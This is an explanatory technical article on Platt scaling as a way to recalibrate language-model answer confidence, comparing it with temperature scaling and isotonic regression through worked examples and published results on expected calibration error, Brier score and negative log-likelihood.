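# Platt scaling of language-model answer confidence: effects on expected calibration error, Brier score and negative log-likelihood

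## Answer confidence and what it means for it to be calibrated

A language model can give an answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely the answer is to be right. These scores are often off in a consistent way. For example, answers given 95% confidence may be right only 80% of the time. Platt scaling corrects the scores without changing the model. It fits a curve to past scores and whether those answers were right, then uses the curve to convert new scores into corrected probabilities.

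Measuring calibration requires pairs of an *answer confidence* and a *correctness label*. The answer confidence is a number between 0 and 1 attached to one answer and read as the probability that the answer is correct. The correctness label is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) gives an example in which a leading model was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and answered Geoffrey Hinton, with 93% certainty. The award went to Michio Sugeno, so the answer confidence is 0.93 and the correctness label is 0.

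A single wrong answer given at 0.93 confidence does not show that 0.93 was too high. A model that is right on 93 of every 100 answers it gives at that confidence is still wrong on seven, and this might be one of them. Telling whether it was too high requires a whole set of labelled answers.

### Where the number comes from

The most direct way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it. In the template from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the model receives the question and its own full answer and must reply with a number from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100. With other prompts, the model gives the answer and the number together. Both methods require only sending and receiving text, so they work even when the model's internal probabilities are unavailable. Companies that sell access to their models often withhold these probabilities, as ffrench-Constant, Yang and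 colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*.

Confidence can also be computed from token probabilities where they are available. A model computes a probability for every token it writes, given the text so far. Multiplying these over the answer gives the probability of that exact string, a measure that Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Models Know When They Do Not Know*. The product shrinks with each extra token, so long answers get low scores merely because they are long. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) therefore uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

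Another way to get a confidence is to show a model the question and the proposed answer in a separate call and ask whether the answer is true. In P(True), the confidence is the probability the model gives to the "true" token, so this method also requires token probabilities. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) computes it from only the scores of the yes and no tokens. If the model instead writes its probability as a number, the method needs only the model's text output. As *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) recounts, Kadavath and colleagues showed in 2022 that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that stated numbers can beat token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, and Xiong and colleagues in 2024 reported systematic overconfidence.

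Confidence can also be estimated by asking a model the same question repeatedly. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) suggests sampling, for example, 20 answers and using the share that agree as the confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) have a second model reduce each answer to a short standard form before counting, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as agreement. This method needs access only to the model's text output, but the computation required grows with the number of samples.

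The most demanding option is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. Training a probe requires access to these hidden states and a set of answers labeled for correctness. Alves and Vermeersch's probe computes a weighted sum of the 2,304 numbers at the last token of the answer.

### Why none of these is yet a probability of being right

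Alves and Vermeersch point out that a model picks one token after another and doesn't compute, at any step, the probability that the whole answer is correct. Token probabilities measure how likely a piece of text is. If a model is certain that the capital of France is Paris but could phrase this in five ways, each phrasing gets only part of the probability.

Token scores also depend on what comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four sets of questions and changed the preceding prompt while keeping each answer and its label fixed. The average token score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. The answers were equally correct in both cases, so at least one of these averages is badly wrong as a probability of correctness.

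Stated confidence can fail to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. When Kim and Kang gave the models either the reference answer or a plausible wrong answer to rate, the models gave the reference answer only 0.056 more confidence on average, and in 46% of pairs they gave both answers the same number. Agreement among samples is misleading whenever a model repeats the same misconception 20 times. Nakkiran and colleagues found that agreement rates were well calibrated on question answering for *base models*, which have learned only to predict text, but not after reinforcement learning to follow instructions or when the model reasoned step by step before answering.

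Even the probe, which learns directly from correctness labels, gave confidence scores that were too low in the experiment by Alves and Vermeersch. This was partly because their training procedure gave correct answers less weight, as there were so many of them.

### Calibration, base rate and discrimination

Confidence is *calibrated* on a set of answers if, for every confidence value p that occurs, a fraction p of the answers with that confidence are correct. For example, 70% of the answers with confidence 0.7 should be correct. In practice, few answers share exactly the same value, so researchers sort them into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy.

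The *base rate* is the share of answers in a set that are correct. It depends on both the model and the questions. In Chhikara's tests, GPT-4o correctly answered 35% of the questions in one hard factual set when it had to produce the answer itself, and 73% when it could choose among four options.

*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, regardless of its scale. It is distinct from calibration, as an example with ten answers can show. Suppose six of the answers are correct, so the base rate is 0.6, and the answers fall into two groups of five. Group A has four correct answers and group B has two.

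| Way of assigning confidence | Group A (4 of 5 correct) | Group B (2 of 5 correct) | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the base rate | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of the group | 0.80 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.71 |
| Near-certainty throughout | 0.99 | 0.95 | No | 0.71 |

A constant confidence of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, since 60% of the answers are correct, but it is useless for deciding which answers to check. The confidences in the last row correctly rank group A above group B, but they average 97% for answers that are right 60% of the time.

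The final column, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. The example has 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs. With the two-level scores, the correct answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, which gives (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. A constant score ties every pair and gets 0.5, and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a conversion that keeps the order, such as turning 0.99 into 0.80 and 0.95 into 0.40, does not change it.

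Real models come close to both extremes. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, found that Gemma3-12B, a small open model, answered 89.2% of a set of school science questions correctly and that its stated confidences were roughly right on average. But their AUROC was 0.509, which means they barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

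Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report a result close to the last row of the table. They had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. These forecasts were made before the attempt, so they differ a little from confidence in a finished answer. On the 87 problems that remained after an audit, the average forecast was 0.617 and the success rate was 0.103. Yet the AUROC was 0.714. The model solved 2 of the 42 problems it had put between 0.50 and 0.59, and 3 of the 8 between 0.80 and 0.89. The AUROC is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes, but the overconfidence is far too large to be chance.

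Discrimination depends a good deal on the choice of signal. On 10,705 answers from one two-billion-parameter model, nearly all to reading-comprehension questions, Alves and Vermeersch measured an AUROC of 0.88 for their probe, 0.80 for token probabilities, 0.72 for a judging call to the same model and 0.57 for the number stated along with the answer. Token probabilities reached 0.80 only when the score covered the answer alone; when it was averaged over everything the model wrote, including formatting, the AUROC fell to 0.64. A model this small is probably poor at judging its own answers, so the judging call and the stated number may do better in larger models.

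### How recent models use the scale

A large part of the problem with stated confidence is that models use so little of the range. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, asking each question three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90 out of 100. Its average confidence was 98.5, while 82.9% of its answers were correct.

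Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. On the 97 answers it rated 90 or above, its average confidence was 94.5 and it was right 94.8% of the time. When irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence, its accuracy on top-rated answers fell to 88.9%, while its average confidence fell only from 94.5 to 93.5.

Shen also found that stated confidence hardly changed with accuracy across eleven small open models and two sets of questions. Accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%, but median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00. Bigger models looked better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to their stated confidence.

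Language models are usually overconfident, but not always. In tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues on 200 multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6 stated confidences across the whole range and was underconfident on average in all four types of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stated confidences that were nearly all either near 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing among four options, or above 80%, so a correction that suits one of these models would harm the other's calibration.

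### What counts as correct

Calibration compares confidence with labels, which depend on the chosen grading rule. *Exact match* accepts only the reference answer, perhaps after standardizing capitalization and punctuation. *Containment* also accepts an answer with extra words around the reference. For code, the grader can run the program and check its output. For free text, researchers increasingly use another language model as a judge. Chhikara uses one to sort answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

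A stricter grading rule lowers the base rate of correct answers but doesn't change the confidences. When Kim and Kang switched from containment to exact match, accuracy fell by 0.106 on average, so a score that was calibrated under the first rule would have been overconfident under the second. Alves and Vermeersch saw the effect in their own probe, which was trained on questions with one reference answer each but evaluated on questions with several acceptable answers. Grading the evaluation answers against a single reference cut the base rate from 0.81 to 0.74 and roughly halved the probe's calibration error, so part of its apparent underconfidence came from having learned a stricter standard.

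Graders also make clear mistakes. Sánchez audited the containment rule used for the figures above and found that it rejected "$8.4M" when the reference answer was "$8.4 million". With irrelevant documents present, 72% of the six models' wrong answers had a confidence of 80 or more under the original grades, compared with about 50% under a provisional regrading. High-confidence errors remain under both gradings, but how common they are depends heavily on the grader.

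*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) shows that labelling errors also affect measures of discrimination, with random errors pulling AUROC towards 0.5. In a set split evenly between right and wrong answers, flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.74. Systematic errors are worse because they can favour one confidence signal over another. Language-model judges are probably the best approximate graders. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) compared several approximate graders with human annotations of 450 answers, and language-model judges agreed with people most closely, while many word-overlap measures did poorly. But a judge's verdict can change with its prompt or from one run to the next.

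A confidence of 0.8 fitted to a particular grader's labels therefore means an 80% chance of passing that grader.

### Logits and the sigmoid

Since stated confidences crowd together near 1, it helps to have a scale that spreads them out. An answer at 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1 of being correct, and an answer at 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1, an elevenfold difference that looks small on the ordinary scale. The *logit* of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds:

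logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The logit of 0.5 is 0, the logit of 0.9 is about 2.20, and the logit of 0.99 is about 4.60. Probabilities below 0.5 have negative logits, such as about −2.20 for 0.1. On this scale, going from 0.90 to 0.99 is the same distance as going from 0.50 to about 0.92. Probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite logit.

The *sigmoid* function goes the other way, from any number z back to a probability:

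sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns 0 into 0.5, 2.20 into 0.9 and −2.20 into 0.1. Platt scaling takes the logit of a confidence, multiplies it by one fitted number, adds a second, and applies the sigmoid to the result.

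## How Platt scaling is fitted and applied

Platt (1999) devised the method for support vector machines, which sort items into two classes by drawing a boundary between them. A support vector machine gives each item a score whose sign indicates the class and whose size grows with the distance from the boundary. The score can be any number, so it isn't a probability. Researchers could already train a similar classifier to produce probabilities directly, but it ran more slowly because its scores depended on many more of the training examples. In *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, Platt trained the support vector machine as usual, then fitted an S-shaped curve to convert its scores to probabilities.

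With language models, the logit of the answer confidence takes the place of the classifier's score, and the two classes are correct and incorrect answers. If p is the original confidence, the corrected confidence q is

q = sigmoid(a · logit(p) + b)

where a is the *slope* and b is the *intercept*. Platt's own formula for a score f is 1 / (1 + exp(A·f + B)), so A and B have the opposite signs to a and b.

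### From labelled answers to a slope and an intercept

Fitting requires a set of answers, called the *fit split*, in which each answer has a confidence and a correctness label. Researchers hold out other labelled answers to evaluate the fit.

The next step is to convert the confidences to logits. Confidences of exactly 0 or 1 have no finite logit, so researchers first *clip* them, or move them slightly inward, for example to 0.001 and 0.999. The limit matters for stated confidences because some models often output 100 out of 100. For example, if the fitting data contain only two confidence values, 1.00 with 75% accuracy and 0.60 with 50% accuracy, the fitted curve maps 1.00 to 0.75 and 0.60 to 0.50 whatever the limit. But it maps a new answer's confidence of 0.90 to 0.62 if the upper limit is 0.99, and to 0.58 if it is 0.999.

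The slope and intercept are then the pair that minimises the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the labels. Each correct answer contributes −ln(q) and each incorrect answer −ln(1 − q), and the NLL is the average of these contributions. An incorrect answer therefore costs 2.30 at a corrected confidence of 0.9 but only 0.69 at 0.5. (Minimising squared error is also possible, but NLL is the standard choice.) If y is the correctness label, two conditions hold at the minimum:

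sum of (q − y) = 0

sum of logit(p) · (q − y) = 0

The first condition means the average corrected confidence equals the fraction of correct answers in the fit split. The second means the remaining errors have no linear trend with the logit, so the curve doesn't tend to be too high for confident answers and too low for the others, or the reverse.

Platt scaling is ordinary logistic regression with one input, so any standard machine-learning toolkit can fit it (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017, *Beyond sigmoids*). *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng) proves that the fitting problem is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global. The solution is unique unless every answer has the same confidence. In that case, many pairs of a and b give the same corrected value, so the data don't determine the slope.

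Lin and colleagues also found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode, which used the last example's label for every example when calculating the loss. Even with this fixed, the code had numerical trouble with probabilities very close to 0 or 1. On 110 fitting problems from one data set, the corrected code averaged 589 overflow errors per problem, while their replacement had none.

Once a and b are fixed, correcting a new answer takes no label and almost no computation. The program clips the confidence as before and applies the formula.

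### A worked example

Suppose a model gives 600 answers a confidence of 0.9, and 75% of them are correct. It gives another 400 a confidence of 0.6, and 50% of those are correct. The model is overconfident at both levels.

Among answers with the same original confidence, the NLL is lowest when the corrected confidence equals their accuracy. So the ideal map turns 0.9 into 0.75 and 0.6 into 0.50. On the logit scale, it turns 2.197 into 1.099 and 0.405 into 0, which gives two equations:

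2.197a + b = 1.099

0.405a + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 1.792a = 1.099, so a ≈ 0.613 and b ≈ −0.249. Both hold exactly, so the corrected confidences are perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 answers.

Suppose a new answer has a confidence of 0.8. Its logit is 1.386, and 0.613 × 1.386 − 0.249 ≈ 0.601. The sigmoid of 0.601 gives a calibrated confidence of about 0.65. No answer in the fit split had a confidence of 0.8, so this value depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

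The fit is exact because there are two numbers to choose and two accuracies to match. With three confidence levels, an exact fit requires the three pairs of logits (one of the confidence, one of the accuracy) to lie on a straight line, and they generally don't. For example, add 200 answers at 0.8, of which 70% are correct. The old line gives these answers 0.65, which is too low. Refitting gives a ≈ 0.615 and b ≈ −0.209:

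| Original confidence | Number of answers | Accuracy | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The average corrected confidence still equals the base rate, but no single level is exactly right.

### What the slope and the intercept do

The two parameters are easiest to interpret in terms of odds. Platt scaling raises the original odds to the power a and multiplies the result by e^b:

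q / (1 − q) = e^b · (p / (1 − p))^a

A slope between 0 and 1 moves confidences towards 0.5, and a slope above 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. The intercept b multiplies all the odds by e^b, so a negative intercept lowers every confidence and a positive one raises every confidence. In the first version of the example, the slope is 0.613 and e^b is about 0.78. An answer at 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. Raising 4 to the power 0.613 gives 2.34, and multiplying by 0.78 gives odds of 1.82 to 1, or a probability of about 0.65.

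With these values, the map lowers any confidence above about 0.34 and raises any below it, so 0.2 would become 0.25. The increase below 0.34 is an extrapolation, because the model was overconfident at both confidence levels in the fit split, and those answers provide no evidence that it is underconfident at 0.2.

Using a plausible slope without fitting it can make forecasts less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed slope of √3, about 1.73, with no intercept, because earlier work had found that language models keep their forecasts too close to 0.5. This raised the Brier score, or mean squared error, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. The forecasts were ensemble averages and apparently were already extreme enough.

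A single intercept is also a compromise when a model is overconfident on some kinds of question and underconfident on others. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which used forecasting questions from nine sources, the model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. The researchers kept one slope but added an offset to the intercept for each source, and they penalized large offsets so that sources with few questions stayed close to the shared curve.

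### Logits or raw probabilities as input

A good correction should leave confidences unchanged if they are already calibrated. Platt scaling on logits can do this with a = 1 and b = 0, because the sigmoid then reverses the logit (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Calibrating LLMs for Text-to-SQL Parsing by Leveraging Sub-clause Frequencies*).

Some implementations use the probability p itself as the input, sigmoid(c·p + d), and no choice of c and d leaves every confidence unchanged. That would require c·p + d to equal the logit of p, which runs from minus infinity to infinity as p goes from 0 to 1, while c·p + d only runs from d to c + d. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated, and c ≈ 4.62 and d ≈ −2.31, which leave confidences of 0.2 and 0.8 unchanged. Then 0.9 becomes 0.86, 0.99 becomes 0.91, and even a confidence of 1 becomes only 0.91.

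Kull and colleagues found this in practice. They applied the raw-probability version to a naive Bayes classifier whose probabilities were already close to calibrated, and both its NLL and its Brier score got worse. Their remedy is *beta calibration*, which has three parameters:

q = sigmoid(a · ln(p) − b · ln(1 − p) + c)

Beta calibration assumes that the scores in each class follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. It fits logit(q) = a · ln(p) − b · ln(1 − p) + c, where p is the original confidence and q is the calibrated one. When a = b, the first two terms combine into a · logit(p), and the formula becomes Platt scaling on logits. The beta calibration paper's warning that Platt scaling can spoil a calibrated classifier therefore applies to Platt scaling on raw probabilities. Even with logits, the fitted slope will rarely be exactly 1 in a finite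 sample, so fitting still adds a small random error to a calibrated model's probabilities.

### Platt's smoothed targets

Platt didn't fit the curve to labels of exactly 1 and 0. If the fit split has N₊ correct and N₋ incorrect answers, the targets are

(N₊ + 1) / (N₊ + 2) for correct answers

1 / (N₋ + 2) for incorrect answers

The first comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a small sample. After N₊ successes in N₊ tries, the estimated chance of another success is slightly below 1. The second comes from applying the same rule to the incorrect answers.

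Smoothing matters most when the fit split is small. For example, a split might have three correct answers, with confidences of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.95, and two incorrect ones, with confidences of 0.60 and 0.70. Every correct answer has higher confidence than every incorrect one, so with ordinary labels of 1 and 0 the NLL keeps falling as the slope grows, and the curve approaches a step that gives new answers a confidence of almost exactly 0 or 1. Smoothing changes the targets to 0.80 for correct answers and 0.25 for incorrect ones, which keeps the slope finite.

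The worked example has 650 correct and 350 incorrect answers, so the smoothed targets are 0.998 and 0.003. Smoothing changes the slope only from 0.613 to 0.610. Plain logistic regression omits smoothing, which makes little difference with hundreds of answers of both kinds. Smoothing also pulls the average corrected confidence slightly away from the base rate. With eight correct and two incorrect answers, the average becomes 0.77 instead of 0.80.

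### Where the logistic curve comes from

The logistic curve is exactly right if the logits of correct answers and of incorrect answers follow two normal distributions (bell curves) with the same variance. Let the means be m₁ for correct answers and m₀ for incorrect ones, let v be the shared variance, and let r be the base rate. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds that an answer with logit z is correct are the log-odds of the base rate plus the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities at z:

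logit(q) = logit(r) + [(z − m₀)² − (z − m₁)²] / (2v)

Both squares contain z², and these terms cancel because the variances are equal. What remains is a straight line in z:

a = (m₁ − m₀) / v

b = logit(r) − (m₁² − m₀²) / (2v)

The slope depends on how far apart the logits of correct and incorrect answers are compared with their spread, so confidence that barely distinguishes the two groups gets a small slope. The base rate affects only the intercept. For example, suppose the logits centre on 3 for correct answers (a confidence of 0.95) and on 2 for incorrect answers (0.88). If both groups have a variance of 2 and the base rate is 0.8, the slope is 0.5 and the intercept is about 0.14. Platt scaling then lowers a confidence of 0.95 to 0.83.

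If the variances differ, the z² terms don't cancel. Kweon (2024), in *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications*, derives the resulting three-parameter curve, sigmoid(a·z² + b·z + c). Unless its parameters are constrained, the curve can assign lower probabilities of being correct as confidence rises beyond some point.

Platt rejected the assumption that support vector machine scores are normally distributed within each class, since they looked closer to exponential. Two exponential densities also give a logistic curve, because the logarithm of their ratio is linear in the score. Kull and colleagues make the more general point that only this log ratio has to be linear, whatever the shape of each density. This matters for stated confidences, which cluster at a few round numbers and are far from normally distributed. Whether their log ratio is close enough to linear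 has to be checked on data.

### Why a positive slope keeps the ranking

Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps confidences in the same order, because taking the logit, multiplying by the slope, adding the intercept and applying the sigmoid all preserve order. Equal confidences also stay equal. AUROC depends only on this ranking, which is why Platt scaling left the AUROC of Alves and Vermeersch's probe at 0.88.

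Shen considers the case where someone accepts answers above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. Every threshold on the corrected scale accepts the same answers as some threshold on the original scale. The correction therefore makes thresholds easier to interpret but can't provide a better set of answers to accept.

If the slope is zero, every answer gets the same confidence, sigmoid(b), and AUROC falls to 0.5. After fitting, this confidence equals the base rate. A slope that is positive but close to zero preserves the ranking but gives every answer nearly the same confidence, which is called *collapse to the base rate*.

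A negative slope reverses the ranking and turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. Fitting gives a negative slope when correct answers have a lower average logit than incorrect ones in the fit split. This can happen by chance when discrimination is weak, or from a mistake such as swapped labels. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) keeps the slope positive by writing it as e^α and fitting α. If a negative slope would fit better, the fitted slope then approaches zero. Shen did not constrain the slope, but it was positive in all 22 fits, even though AUROC on the test questions was slightly below 0.5 in five of them.

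### Temperature scaling and the limit at one half

*Temperature scaling* is Platt scaling without the intercept:

q = sigmoid(logit(p) / T)

The temperature T is positive, and the slope is 1/T. A temperature above 1 moves confidences towards 0.5 and one below 1 moves them away from 0.5, but no finite temperature moves a confidence to 0.5 or across it. In the worked example, NLL is lowest at a temperature of about 2.06. This temperature turns 0.9 into 0.74 and 0.6 into 0.55, so the lower group remains five percentage points too confident.

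Temperature scaling is a special case of Platt scaling with no intercept, as Liu and colleagues' formulas show, although they call the two methods equivalent when an answer is simply right or wrong. Shen proves that the missing intercept can matter a lot. Suppose every confidence is above 0.5 and the model's accuracy is below 0.5. Every logit is then positive and stays positive after division by the temperature T, so every corrected confidence is still above 0.5 and their average must exceed the accuracy.

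Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. An average of absolute gaps can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average gap, and the average gap is the overall mean confidence minus the overall accuracy. So for every T,

ECE ≥ mean corrected confidence − accuracy > 0.5 − accuracy

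If a model is right 25% of the time and always states more than 50% confidence, temperature scaling keeps its confidences above 0.5, so its ECE stays above 0.25 at any temperature. Platt scaling can reduce the ECE further because a negative intercept can move confidences below 0.5. For instance, a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of −1.3 change a confidence of 0.9 to 0.25.

### Eleven small models compared

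In an August 2026 study, Shen tested how much this matters on eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Shen prompted each model for an answer letter and a whole-number confidence. For each model and task, Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions and measured ECE with ten equal-width bins on the remaining 1,271 ARC or 617 TruthfulQA questions.

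The table gives the ECE for each combination. A dagger marks the eight cases in which the temperature search ended at its upper limit of 100.

| Model | Task | Accuracy (%) | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ARC | 33.7 | 0.497 | 0.168† | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| | TruthfulQA | 22.4 | 0.631 | 0.283† | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ARC | 66.5 | 0.210 | 0.139 | 0.091 | 0.084 |
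| | TruthfulQA | 42.9 | 0.412 | 0.101† | 0.116 | 0.071 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | ARC | 75.0 | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| | TruthfulQA | 59.0 | 0.389 | 0.052 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC | 87.9 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| | TruthfulQA | 69.2 | 0.211 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ARC | 91.8 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |
| | TruthfulQA | 78.5 | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.071 | 0.101 |
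| Llama3.2-1B | ARC | 26.4 | 0.546 | 0.240† | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| | TruthfulQA | 24.8 | 0.539 | 0.254† | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Llama3.2-3B | ARC | 63.5 | 0.240 | 0.110 | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| | TruthfulQA | 41.6 | 0.425 | 0.089† | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Llama3.1-8B | ARC | 75.8 | 0.164 | 0.114 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| | TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 0.401 | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Gemma3-1B | ARC | 25.5 | 0.687 | 0.262† | 0.030 | 0.028 |
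| | TruthfulQA | 23.7 | 0.675 | 0.278† | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| Gemma3-4B | ARC | 72.6 | 0.224 | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 |
| | TruthfulQA | 41.2 | 0.541 | 0.104 | 0.091 | 0.096 |
| Gemma3-12B | ARC | 89.2 | 0.068 | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.048 |
| | TruthfulQA | 67.1 | 0.262 | 0.066 | 0.085 | 0.028 |

Gemma3-1B on ARC is the clearest case. It answered 25.5% of the questions correctly, so temperature scaling could not reduce its ECE below 0.245. Its raw ECE was 0.687, which fell to 0.262 with the best temperature and to 0.030 with Platt scaling.

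Shen writes that the eight daggered cases came within one percentage point of the bound, but in the table only five did. The other three were between 1.5 and 3 points above it. The cap on the temperature probably explains some of this. If a confidence of 1.00 is clipped to 0.999999, its logit is 13.8, and dividing that by a temperature of 100 still gives a corrected confidence of 0.53.

The paper also states that Platt scaling improved every row and always beat temperature scaling, but in its table Platt scaling had a higher ECE than temperature scaling in six of the 22 rows and tied in one. For Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, it raised the ECE from 0.023 to 0.033. There was little to correct, and 200 questions are too few for such a fine adjustment. Platt scaling sets the average confidence to the accuracy on the fit split, and at 91.8% accuracy, the accuracy on 200 random questions has a standard error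 of about 1.9 percentage points.

Averaged over all 22 rows, ECE was 0.343 before correction, 0.122 with temperature scaling and 0.055 with Platt scaling. Most of the difference between the two methods comes from the daggered rows. On the other 14 rows, ECE averaged 0.072 with temperature scaling and 0.051 with Platt scaling. The comparison is slightly uneven because Shen chose each temperature to minimise ECE on the fit split but fitted Platt scaling by logistic regression.

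### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* fits the best non-decreasing step function from confidence to correctness, without assuming a logistic shape. The usual algorithm starts with the accuracy at each confidence level and merges neighbouring levels whenever the higher confidence has the lower accuracy. For example, if 200 answers at 0.8 are 80% correct and 600 answers at 0.9 are 75% correct, the algorithm assigns all 800 a calibrated confidence of 76.25%, their combined accuracy.

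For the two confidence levels in the worked example, isotonic regression gives 0.75 and 0.50, the same as Platt scaling. The methods differ for a new answer with a confidence of 0.8. Platt scaling gives 0.65, while isotonic regression with a step function gives either 0.75 or 0.50, depending on where the step is. Some software instead draws a straight line between the two points, which gives 0.67.

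In Shen's table, isotonic regression had a slightly lower average ECE than Platt scaling (0.051 against 0.055). It was better in 12 rows, worse in seven and tied in three. But it merged an average of 20.2 confidence levels into 5.3, and in the worst cases into one. A threshold can't separate answers whose levels have been merged. Shen used Platt scaling for the rest of the study because it kept every level distinct. It is less clear that the lost distinctions were worth keeping, since the AUROC of these models was between 0.47 and 0.66.

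Isotonic regression also needs more labelled answers, because it estimates a separate accuracy for each step. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured this on Laya, a model that reads a text and gives a probability for each of several options. They grouped 1,065 questions by type and number of options and fitted a separate correction for each group. Temperature scaling came close to its lowest ECE with about 10 labelled questions per group. Platt scaling needed about 20 to reach a comparably low ECE, and isotonic regression needed about 80. With 320 per group, Platt scaling had the lowest ECE.

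Their temperature rescaled the scores of all the options together, so with twelve options it could lower the top option's probability to 1/12. With a single stated confidence, temperature can't lower a value that starts above one half to below one half. All the questions were synthetic and labeled by a language model, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other data.

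## What ECE, Brier score and negative log-likelihood each measure

Shen compared the correction methods by ECE, but Platt scaling is fitted by minimising NLL, and forecasters have long used the Brier score. The same correction can look more helpful by one measure than by another, because ECE depends only on the gap between confidence and accuracy, while the Brier score and NLL also depend on how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

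### Formulas and a worked example

Take n answers, where answer i has confidence pᵢ and correctness label yᵢ. For ECE, researchers commonly use 10 or 15 bins of equal width. If bin k contains nₖ answers with mean confidence confₖ and accuracy accₖ, then

ECE = sum over bins of (nₖ / n) · |confₖ − accₖ|

Brier score = mean of (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

NLL = mean of −[yᵢ · ln(pᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) · ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower is better for all three metrics. ECE and the Brier score range from 0 to 1, while NLL has no upper limit because the penalty for an incorrect answer grows without bound as its confidence approaches 1.

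In the earlier example, 600 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 75% of them are correct, while 400 have a confidence of 0.6 and 50% of them are correct. The exact fit maps 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.6 to 0.50. Before this correction, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.10, so ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13.

For the Brier score, a correct answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 and an incorrect one scores 0.81, so at 75% accuracy these answers average 0.21. The answers at 0.6 average 0.26, so the overall Brier score is 0.6 × 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.26 = 0.230. The same calculation with negative natural logarithms gives averages of 0.655 for the answers at 0.9 and 0.714 for those at 0.6, so the overall NLL is 0.678.

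| Measure | Original confidences | After the exact fit | Always stating the base rate, 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.130 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.2300 | 0.2125 | 0.2275 |
| NLL | 0.678 | 0.615 | 0.647 |

The original confidences have a slightly worse Brier score and NLL than stating 0.65 for every answer, while the corrected confidences do better on both. ECE is 0 in the last two columns.

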